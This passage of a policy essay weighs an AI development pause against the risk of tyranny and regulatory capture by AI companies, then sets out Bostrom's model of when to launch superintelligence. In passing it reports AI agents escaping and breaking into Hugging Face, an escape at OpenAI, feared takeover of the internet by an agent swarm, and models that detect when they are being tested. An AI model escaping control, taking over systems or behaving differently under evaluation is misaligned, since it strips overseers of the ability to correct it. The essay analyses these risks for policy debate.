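The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that restricting AI might involve limiting knowledge about it to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The magazine objects that this would give a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, a monopoly at everyone else's expense. Ball had made nearly the same complaint against a ban a year earlier. His views are consistent if he regards restriction as a last resort, but it is striking that a leading opponent of a ban comes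 close to supporting one when he imagines AI-run companies outcompeting human-run ones.

In late November, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei thought humans would and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Anthropic disputed this and said it trains Claude to preserve human control. The newsletter Obsolete reports that Axios also described an old Anthropic slide, revealed through litigation, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box".

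Amodei called it absurd to claim that he wants humans to surrender free will to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his argument that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Critics can still point to his prediction in late 2024, cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will give orders to humans. However, the reports don't show that he wants this to happen.

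His rivals quickly rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said society should not accept one, and Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei complained that some chief executives repeat slogans about AI being only a tool without changing their products. He has a point, because disapproving of a handover doesn't stop the competition that Ball describes. Some people openly plan for a handover. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* imagines people answering AI systems' questions about philosophy and human values, in effect as the AIs' assistants.

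Someone who rejects both a handover and a pause needs another way to keep companies from gradually giving up control. Amodei's answer includes democratic oversight and limits on AI building its own successors. In Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critic objects that nobody voted to build AI that replaces people. The article also quotes Amodei telling CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, so he would prefer some joint governance by elected governments. That would spread power more widely than a national project, but governments would still have to agree on enforceable limits.

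### A pause that exempts the armed forces

A pause would do little for liberty if it stopped companies but let armies continue. Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that governments care about military rivals and well-organised interest groups, and have little incentive to care about harm that falls abroad or after the next election. They regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, while racing one another to build nuclear weapons. He expects them to treat AI similarly, holding back useful products while developing the uses most dangerous to everyone, such as autonomous weapons, propaganda and predictive policing.

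Tabarrok adds that even successful campaigners lose control of their laws. He says the sweeping laws the American environmental movement won in the 1970s now exempt some oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms, and so obstruct the shift to clean energy. An AI safety law could end up with similar exemptions.

Bostrom also fears that an exemption for national security would help anyone planning a coup. The best solution is to have no exemption. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay suggested that people who don't want governments to do bad work on AI should campaign for laws against it. The 2025 Statement makes no exception for armies, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would bind governments too. Another commenter compared regulation to surgery on a dying patient, which often goes wrong but may still be the best chance.

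But Tabarrok's argument is about what governments are likely to pass, so proposing a better policy doesn't answer it. A government that saw superintelligence as a weapon would find it hard to let a rival's inspectors into its military data centres. Even under a strict ban on training, armies would keep the models they already had.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep The Future Human* that turning away from the race to artificial general intelligence would improve national security. An army gains nothing by building a system it can't control. Aguirre wants people to build "Tool AI" instead, which would avoid combining high autonomy, broad abilities and high intelligence in one system. He accepts that power concentration would still be a concern, and a tool that reliably obeys its owner may even be better for a dictator than an AI with a will of its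 own.

### Freezing the leaders in place, or sharing AI widely

A pause could also protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Under the institute's draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can act quickly, though other powerful countries might join later. Perhaps for decades, the limit on training would legally bar a Brazilian or Indian developer from using as much computing as today's leaders used to become strong.

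Supporters can answer that a pause would at least keep existing leads from growing. Without one, countries with few chips might fall much further behind, and a country with superintelligence could leave all the others powerless. Scher and colleagues also expect the United States to lose its technological lead under their treaty, so the treaty would not preserve every present advantage. Whether a pause would protect companies' advantages is a separate question from whether they want one for that reason.

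Other critics of a pause would rather spread AI than restrict it. If anyone can download a strong model, citizens can use it to examine what their government is doing, small companies can compete with large ones, and outside researchers can search it for hidden loyalties. For now, downloadable models are near enough to the best closed ones to make this a realistic alternative.

Sharing a model doesn't give people the computers to run it at scale. Colossus 2 has about 92,000 times the computing power of the 16 chips that the draft would let someone keep at home. Given the same model, Colossus 2's owner could run thousands of copies for each one a small group could run. Nobody can recall a downloadable model if it turns out to be dangerous. Governments could, however, pause the training of stronger models while encouraging companies to release existing ones. That would spread today's abilities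 without adding new ones, but it would make misuse of existing models harder to stop.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone will gain the decisive lead that all this assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations mostly staying in control. If they are right, they think, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. They prefer to build resilience, so that society can absorb shocks and recover. AI abilities have advanced very fast since they wrote this in 2025. But they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people adopt it, and Ball's remark about unemployment suggests that adoption is slower.

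### Comparing the two risks

Suppose, for illustration, that developers have a 50 per cent chance of building superintelligence that its owners can control, and that the owners then have a 10 per cent chance of taking permanent power. The risk of tyranny by the owners would be 5 per cent, and a pause that halved it would remove 2.5 percentage points. The earlier estimates of the risk that a pause would itself cause tyranny were 1.5 per cent if governments usually gave up when enforcement became difficult, and 9 per cent if they usually pressed on. The pause would therefore reduce the total risk of tyranny in the first case and raise it in the second. Even if the owners were 30 per cent likely to take power, the pause would remove 7.5 points, which is less than the 9 it would add if governments usually pressed on.

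Nobody knows these figures, and the halving is perhaps the most doubtful. A pause delays the day when a few people control superintelligence, and it reduces the risk only if people use the time to make such control harder to abuse. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might require progress on power concentration before they lift the halt. Without such a condition, the same few people might take control later.

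The dangers would also arrive at different speeds. Tyranny through enforcement of a pause would probably take years, because governments would have to pass laws, hire inspectors and build surveillance systems, mostly in public. A coup with advanced AI might take days. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to respond, but only if they noticed it while companies and governments still needed them.

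The clearest advantage of a pause is that people could more easily overthrow a government that abused it. An oppressive government that enforced a pause would still need human police, inspectors and taxpayers, because the pause would forbid the AI that could replace them. Those people could refuse, strike or rebel, as people have under other tyrannies. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might not need any of them. This advantage disappears if the governments enforcing the pause keep developing AI in secret, or if existing models can already do most of a police state's work. Someone who fears tyranny more than extinction therefore has reason to support a pause that restricts armies as strictly as companies, and to oppose one that doesn't.

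## Whether a pause serves the companies that ask for it

By late 2026, some of the most prominent calls to slow AI down came from the companies closest to building superintelligence. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a coordinated slowdown in September, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours. People who fear concentrated power have good reason to ask whether the rules of a slowdown would protect these companies from competition.

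### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. An airline has a lot at stake in a rule on routes and can pay people to study every draft, while each passenger loses a few dollars and never hears about it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

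In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how sincere campaigners can help people who profit from a law. Some American states banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on religious grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who never had to meet the Baptists, liked the laws because they profited from having no legal competition that day.

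Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. In his account, the bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if the government approved a few AI suppliers and kept out start-ups and free models. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the biggest banks had after the 2008 financial crisis. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) recounts his later claim that Biden administration officials told him AI would be "two or three big companies working closely with the government". He acknowledged paraphrasing some of their remarks. If his account is roughly right, officials may favour a few large companies simply because they are easier to supervise.

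Yandle's theory predicts that politicians will choose whichever version of a popular rule also makes somebody money, though the Baptists can still be right about alcohol. To find out whether politicians are doing this with AI, one has to look at the details of the rules.

### What Amodei proposed

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because he believed recursive self-improvement had been speeding up AI progress since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, which followed the escape of about 1,200 AI agents, and feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from models that weak. Now, he said, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

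He wanted evaluators inside the companies, common limits for developers in democratic countries, and talks with China. He also wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what his critics accuse him of wanting.

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a law:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
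2. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block training as well as release.
3. Evaluators with almost the same access as employees would work inside every frontier company.
4. Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
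5. An agency would set safety requirements for each level of ability and stop developers who didn't meet them.

He compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Research on safety and security would probably be exempt. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

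### Sacks and the cartel charge

David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's science and technology council, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he argued the two companies are the leading developers and can simply agree not to build superintelligence. He objected to the legal changes they wanted, saying they should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law, which protects competition, "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, the companies' duty to pay for harm their products cause.

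Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down alone, but rivals who agree to slow down together take a legal risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. American regulators withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

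A company that slows down alone also loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Sacks's advice doesn't address this incentive.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the economic case against coordination. It argues that developers spend enormous sums on training because they fear rivals will overtake them, and that if they all slowed down, each could spend less without that risk. The article compares Amodei's plan to the old railway cartels, which lobbied for laws making companies publish their rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others. Evaluators would similarly let AI companies check on one another.

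A sincere safety agreement would also need coordination and inspection, because companies would slow down only if their rivals did, and they would want proof. So asking for these doesn't show a company's motive. The terms of the agreement are better evidence. Rivals who agree to test models before training stronger ones might be protecting the public, but they don't need to discuss prices or customers to do that. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, and a government official could attend them and publish the minutes. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they also want safety talks.

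### Karpf and the evaluators

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, believes Amodei is sincere and supports a slowdown. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that the industry can't restrain itself, because companies abandon good intentions when they conflict with business. He notes that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators invited in by companies would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, so a severe audit would have put that income at risk. Karpf also expects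 evaluators on ordinary salaries to eventually apply for jobs at the companies they inspect.

Karpf (2026) would rather make the companies pay for the damage. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he writes that they would slow themselves down if they were liable when their models hacked websites and officials enforced this strictly.

Amodei's November essay meets some of these objections. Companies would have to accept evaluators, who might work for the government, and the government could block a model. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants companies that obey the new law to remain open to lawsuits, though he would hold them responsible only if they failed to take reasonable care. From 9 December 2026, European law will apply strict liability to software, so victims will have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness.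 Strict liability would still leave the gap that Ball conceded, which is that nobody could sue after human extinction.

Conservative critics focus on the evaluators' connections. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative notes that it receives funding from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

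METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was highly critical, which is some evidence that METR judges honestly, but not that it has power over the company. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, since a harsh report could lose it a contract worth $200 million a year.

### Which rules would hurt smaller rivals?

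After Amodei's November essay, Sacks complained that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, but companies making small custom models could not. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports this as a charge of "regulatory capture". Suppose that risk reports and audits cost $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on them, while a company with revenue of $20 million would spend 50 per cent.

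Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei says the regulation he supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". But a critic quoted by Hot Air, a conservative website, says Anthropic has circulated a draft in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's strongest models use.

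At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, 10^25 operations would take about 2.8 million hours on one H100 chip. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, the run would cost $5.6 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A run of 10^26 operations would cost $56 million, and one of 10^27 would cost $560 million. So the choice of threshold largely determines whether the law covers only the largest companies or also their young competitors. Anthropic's draft would not fit Amodei's description well unless it protected small companies in some other way.

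The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the leading developers while those a few months behind kept catching up.

Rules on downloadable models could matter more than any fee. A developer can't recall a model that people have copied, so a duty to be able to shut models down would amount to a ban on releasing them for download. That would remove cheap competitors to Anthropic and OpenAI. Safety campaigners have a separate reason to want such a rule, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. But these models have defensive uses. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face used GLM, an open model, to analyse the July attack because Claude's safeguards blocked the work.

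A real pause on training would give the leading companies' rivals time to catch up, as the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have. The leaders would save money but have no better models to sell. Hot Air reports that Chinese open models already cost up to 30 times less. It also puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion, a valuation that presumably depends on investors expecting much stronger products. The leaders would gain from a pause mainly if the law also kept cheaper models off the market. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore much stronger against a licensing system than against a ban on stronger models.

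### What the companies lobbied for

The companies' lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive models. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that would narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* describes, and called for a federal transparency standard. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September.

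In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

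Six weeks later Amodei asked for government or licensed evaluators, power to block models even if they posed no imminent risk, and freedom for states to go further in most areas. Criticism may have changed the company's position, or Amodei's essays may be stricter than what its lobbyists request. The next draft bill will be better evidence of the company's position than either essay.

Anthropic often sought lighter rules than safety campaigners wanted, and OpenAI fought some rules outright, so this record doesn't look like a steady campaign for heavy licensing. Other companies and investors lobby against regulation altogether. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, mentions Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If self-interest discredits people who ask for rules, it also discredits the companies and investors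 who oppose them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest listing on record, raising $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its CEO, Amodei, announced the delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an engineer's blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the new start date. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin training. The company kept releasing products, including new Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

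The delay is probably genuine. Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal trouble, and had warned investors that safety measures might cost it revenue. The share price rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

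A six-week pause by Anthropic alone would do very little to make the world safer. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Rival companies are still training models, and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. Six weeks can still hurt a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. A company acting alone can therefore lose a lot while barely protecting the public, which is a serious problem for Sacks's suggestion that the companies just slow down.

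A compulsory wait would do more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. If the delay grew in proportion, a 90-day wait would add about six months, still well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

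### Campaigners who want more than the companies do

Unlike the Baptists and bootleggers in Yandle's story, who wanted the same law, many supporters of an AI pause want a law that the companies oppose. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which Amodei's plan wouldn't provide. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by promoting his and Sanders's ban, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. VandeHei and Allen write that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want their own employers to stop training new models.

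Some of these campaigners have financial ties to the companies. Townhall points out that two of Anthropic's early investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund AI safety groups. But Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose Statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. An investor who cared only about Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to fund a campaign to outlaw its most ambitious product.

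Companies could still benefit from the campaign for a pause without the campaigners' consent. If Congress rejected the Sanders and Casar bill but felt that it had to do something, it might pass a milder law that companies had helped to write. The public alarm raised by campaigners would then have helped to pass a law that gave them little of what they asked for.

### When motive matters

A chief executive with a bad motive can still make a sound argument, and other people can check it. But some of Amodei's claims depend on trusting him. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. A company worth $1.5 trillion has a powerful reason never to reach that conclusion, so outsiders would need to judge whether it can. Sacks and Andreessen deserve the same scrutiny when they ask people to trust their account of events, since both have invested in companies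 that strict rules might hurt.

Motives also matter when companies help to write the rules. Jeff Hauser, who runs a group that studies corporate influence on government, told Chalfant that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security answered that governments know too little about AI to manage without them. Lawmakers could hear the companies' evidence in public but have officials set the thresholds. They could also charge every large developer a fee and let an agency choose and pay the evaluators, so that no company hired its own evaluators. After Enron, Congress didn't have to decide whether Andersen's accountants had been greedy or careless before it barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and set up a board to inspect the auditors.

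## What waiting costs and who bears the cost

Even a pause that no company had exploited would do harm. If superintelligence could cure the diseases that now kill people, anyone who died of them during a pause would have lost a chance to live, and governments would have consulted very few of these people before pausing.

In his working paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom measures this cost in deaths, about 170,000 every day. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but Bostrom thinks one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He prefers this to Russian roulette, the comparison that critics of the AI race often use.

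At that rate, about 62 million people die each year, and about 21 million would die in the 126 days that Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait between models to add. The true toll of waiting would be lower because some of those people would have died anyway, new treatments need trials and factories, and the launch might have killed everyone.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts by comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with no launch at all. He uses three quantities:

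- **x** is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once.
- **40 years** is the average remaining life without superintelligence. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference.
- **1,400 years** is the average remaining life if the launch succeeds. He assumes that medicine would then keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year.

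Launching raises expected remaining life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

A launch would give people more expected years of life whenever the risk of extinction is below about 97 per cent. At a 90 per cent risk, for example, people would have 140 expected years with a launch and 40 without one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median expert forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent, though 38 to 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of some disaster on that scale.

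The result doesn't depend on people living 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. At a 10 per cent risk, it would need to add only about four and a half years to justify the risk. Anyone who cares only about the expected lifespan of people now alive therefore has a strong reason to oppose a permanent ban.

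But expected lifespan is a poor test by itself. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and let the other four live for 1,400 years. The average would be 56 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch, yet hardly anyone would think the launch justified.

### How long to wait

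Most supporters of a pause want to delay superintelligence until it is safe, so Bostrom's second model is more relevant to them. Safety research now removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Here m0 is the yearly risk of dying before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), m1 is the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the danger from AI falls. If safety research removes 10 per cent of the danger each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is about eight months.

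The table shows Bostrom's best waiting times for other assumptions. His own table gives 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, but a reader pointed out that his formula gives 31.4 years.

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
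| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. A short wait is enough if research moves very fast, and waiting is pointless if it achieves almost nothing.

These waits are probably too short, because the model greatly overstates how many people die in the first few years. A constant 2.5 per cent annual risk of death gives an average of 40 more years of life, but it also implies about 208 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The actual risk is low for young people and rises with age.

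The assumed number of deaths matters a lot when the starting risk is 20 per cent. A year of safety research would cut that risk to 18 per cent, saving 166 million lives in expectation. If 208 million people died that year and a launch had an 80 per cent chance of saving them, waiting would lose about as many lives. With the real figure of 62 million deaths, waiting would lose about 50 million. The formula then gives a wait of roughly ten years instead of eight months, if safety research kept up its pace. At a 5 per cent starting risk, the formula still gives no wait.

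Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is, and discounting future benefits also makes waiting more attractive. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never comparison falls from 97 to 44 per cent, and the wait lengthens from eight months to 2.6 years.

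Bostrom then supposes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, which favours an earlier launch. He also supposes that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. With all these changes, if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about a year for a 20 per cent starting risk and 8.4 years for a 50 per cent one. After the 8.4-year wait, the launch would still have a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. The British limit on risk to the public would allow about 0.1 per cent over a decade. A surgeon's patient may sensibly accept far more than that, so much depends on whether humanity is in the patient's position.

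### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the model has treated every year of safety research as equally useful, but Bostrom expects a late pause to help most. He therefore splits the time before launch into two phases, one before anyone can build AGI and one after, when developers could launch it but hold back.

In his main examples, safety research in the second phase starts at a pace that would remove 70 per cent of the risk in a year, and keeps that pace for 3.6 months. It then slows to 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and finally 2 per cent a year. About 30 per cent of the risk is gone after the first 3.6 months, and nearly half after 16 months.

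Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year until it arrives. The risk on arrival would be about 12 per cent. The best pause would last 3.6 months and cut the risk to about 8 per cent. If launching today carried a 50 per cent risk instead, the best pause would last 1.3 years.

Bostrom also asks what would be best if someone could speed up the first phase. In the 20 per cent example, the answer is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The risk at launch would be about 10 per cent instead of 8, but people would get the benefits four years earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because slowing down does most to reduce the risk once AGI has been built and is close to launch.

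This is an argument for pausing just before the end of development rather than stopping training years before AGI, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which pauses once models match human geniuses, is closer to Bostrom's advice, though it delays superintelligence for far longer than he suggests. If METR is right that AI research is already speeding up, the point at which to pause may come sooner than a five-year first phase implies.

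However, the paper assumes these sudden gains in safety and does not measure them. The o3 experiment gives the idea some support, since the fault showed clearly only late in training. But a nearly finished system is the most dangerous one to keep in a laboratory, as the escape at OpenAI in July suggests. Developers would also have to stop at the right moment, even though rivals might be only months behind.

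Bostrom also considers a version with safety tests. Developers test the system each time research has cut the risk by another 20 per cent, and a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30 per cent of the time. Developers then do better to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing than to fix a launch date in advance. Real tests may be less informative, since some models can tell when they are being tested.

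### Who loses by waiting

People with little time left lose most from a delay. If safety research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the formula implies that someone with ten years to live would do best with an immediate launch at any risk below 48 per cent. Under the same assumption, someone with 60 years left would do best to wait about four years if the risk started at 20 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low yearly risk of dying that Bostrom expects after superintelligence, so a few years' delay would barely reduce that person's life expectancy.

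Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The poor have less to lose and more to gain, and they tend to have fewer years left, even though poor countries have younger populations. Many moral views give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, which moves the best launch date earlier still.

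The legislators, officials and researchers who would decide on a pause are mostly healthy and well off by the world's standards. They could reasonably choose a ten-year delay for themselves, but a cancer patient who disagreed would not live to see it end. Bostrom's worry that a pause might never end rests partly on the same difference in interests. Mill's argument that banning sales infringes the buyer's liberty also applies most strongly to patients with no other treatment.

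A dying leader with the power to launch early would do a similar wrong to children, who had time to wait for a safer system. The launch would put nearly their whole lives at risk, but only the few remaining years of the old.

The argument is weaker for the poor than for the sick. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa, although doctors have known for decades how to prevent and treat it. Those children need money and clinics more urgently than new science. Superintelligence might make treatment so cheap that everyone could have it, but its owners would have to choose to share it, and the 1,400-year average is based on the assumption that they would.

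Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view some people hold, that a life of about 70 years is full and living much longer adds little. On that view the best launch date would be much later, because the old would have little to gain and the young could lose a normal lifespan. Bostrom argues that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

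### What the model leaves out

The model counts only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, human extinction is bad because it kills 8.3 billion people, and the loss of later generations counts for nothing. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran the model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to benefit future generations. In the 20 per cent case, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every wait in Bostrom's first timing table grew by at least four years. Another reader objected that any earlier generation that followed the model's reasoning would have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality.

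Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his whole moral outlook. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He added that voters and governments put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now. This is true of their spending, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to extinction. Most people would be horrified to learn that nobody could have children any more, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily.

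Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that the calculation leaves out much of what living people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and many want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agrees that concern for children favours waiting, but says concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining it, and notes that most devices are already mysterious to their users. He says only that the wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis, which he left for possible future work. That is a large omission, because this wish is a main reason for wanting a pause.

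Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these odds. He guesses that most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Acting on the model anyway would mean overriding people's stated wishes for their supposed good. His guess isn't survey evidence, but the model has no evidence on this either. Its figure for how much people value extra years comes from health economics, which studies choices between ordinary lifespans.

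The model also includes only two outcomes, extinction and a long, good life, but a small group that controlled superintelligence might keep people alive for centuries under its rule. Anyone who considers permanent tyranny about as bad as extinction should add its probability to x, and anyone who considers it worse should add more.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". An earlier passage limits the paper to people now alive. Haggstrom calls that passage "a kind of deniability clause" and argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speeding up AI, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

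### What people could have during a pause

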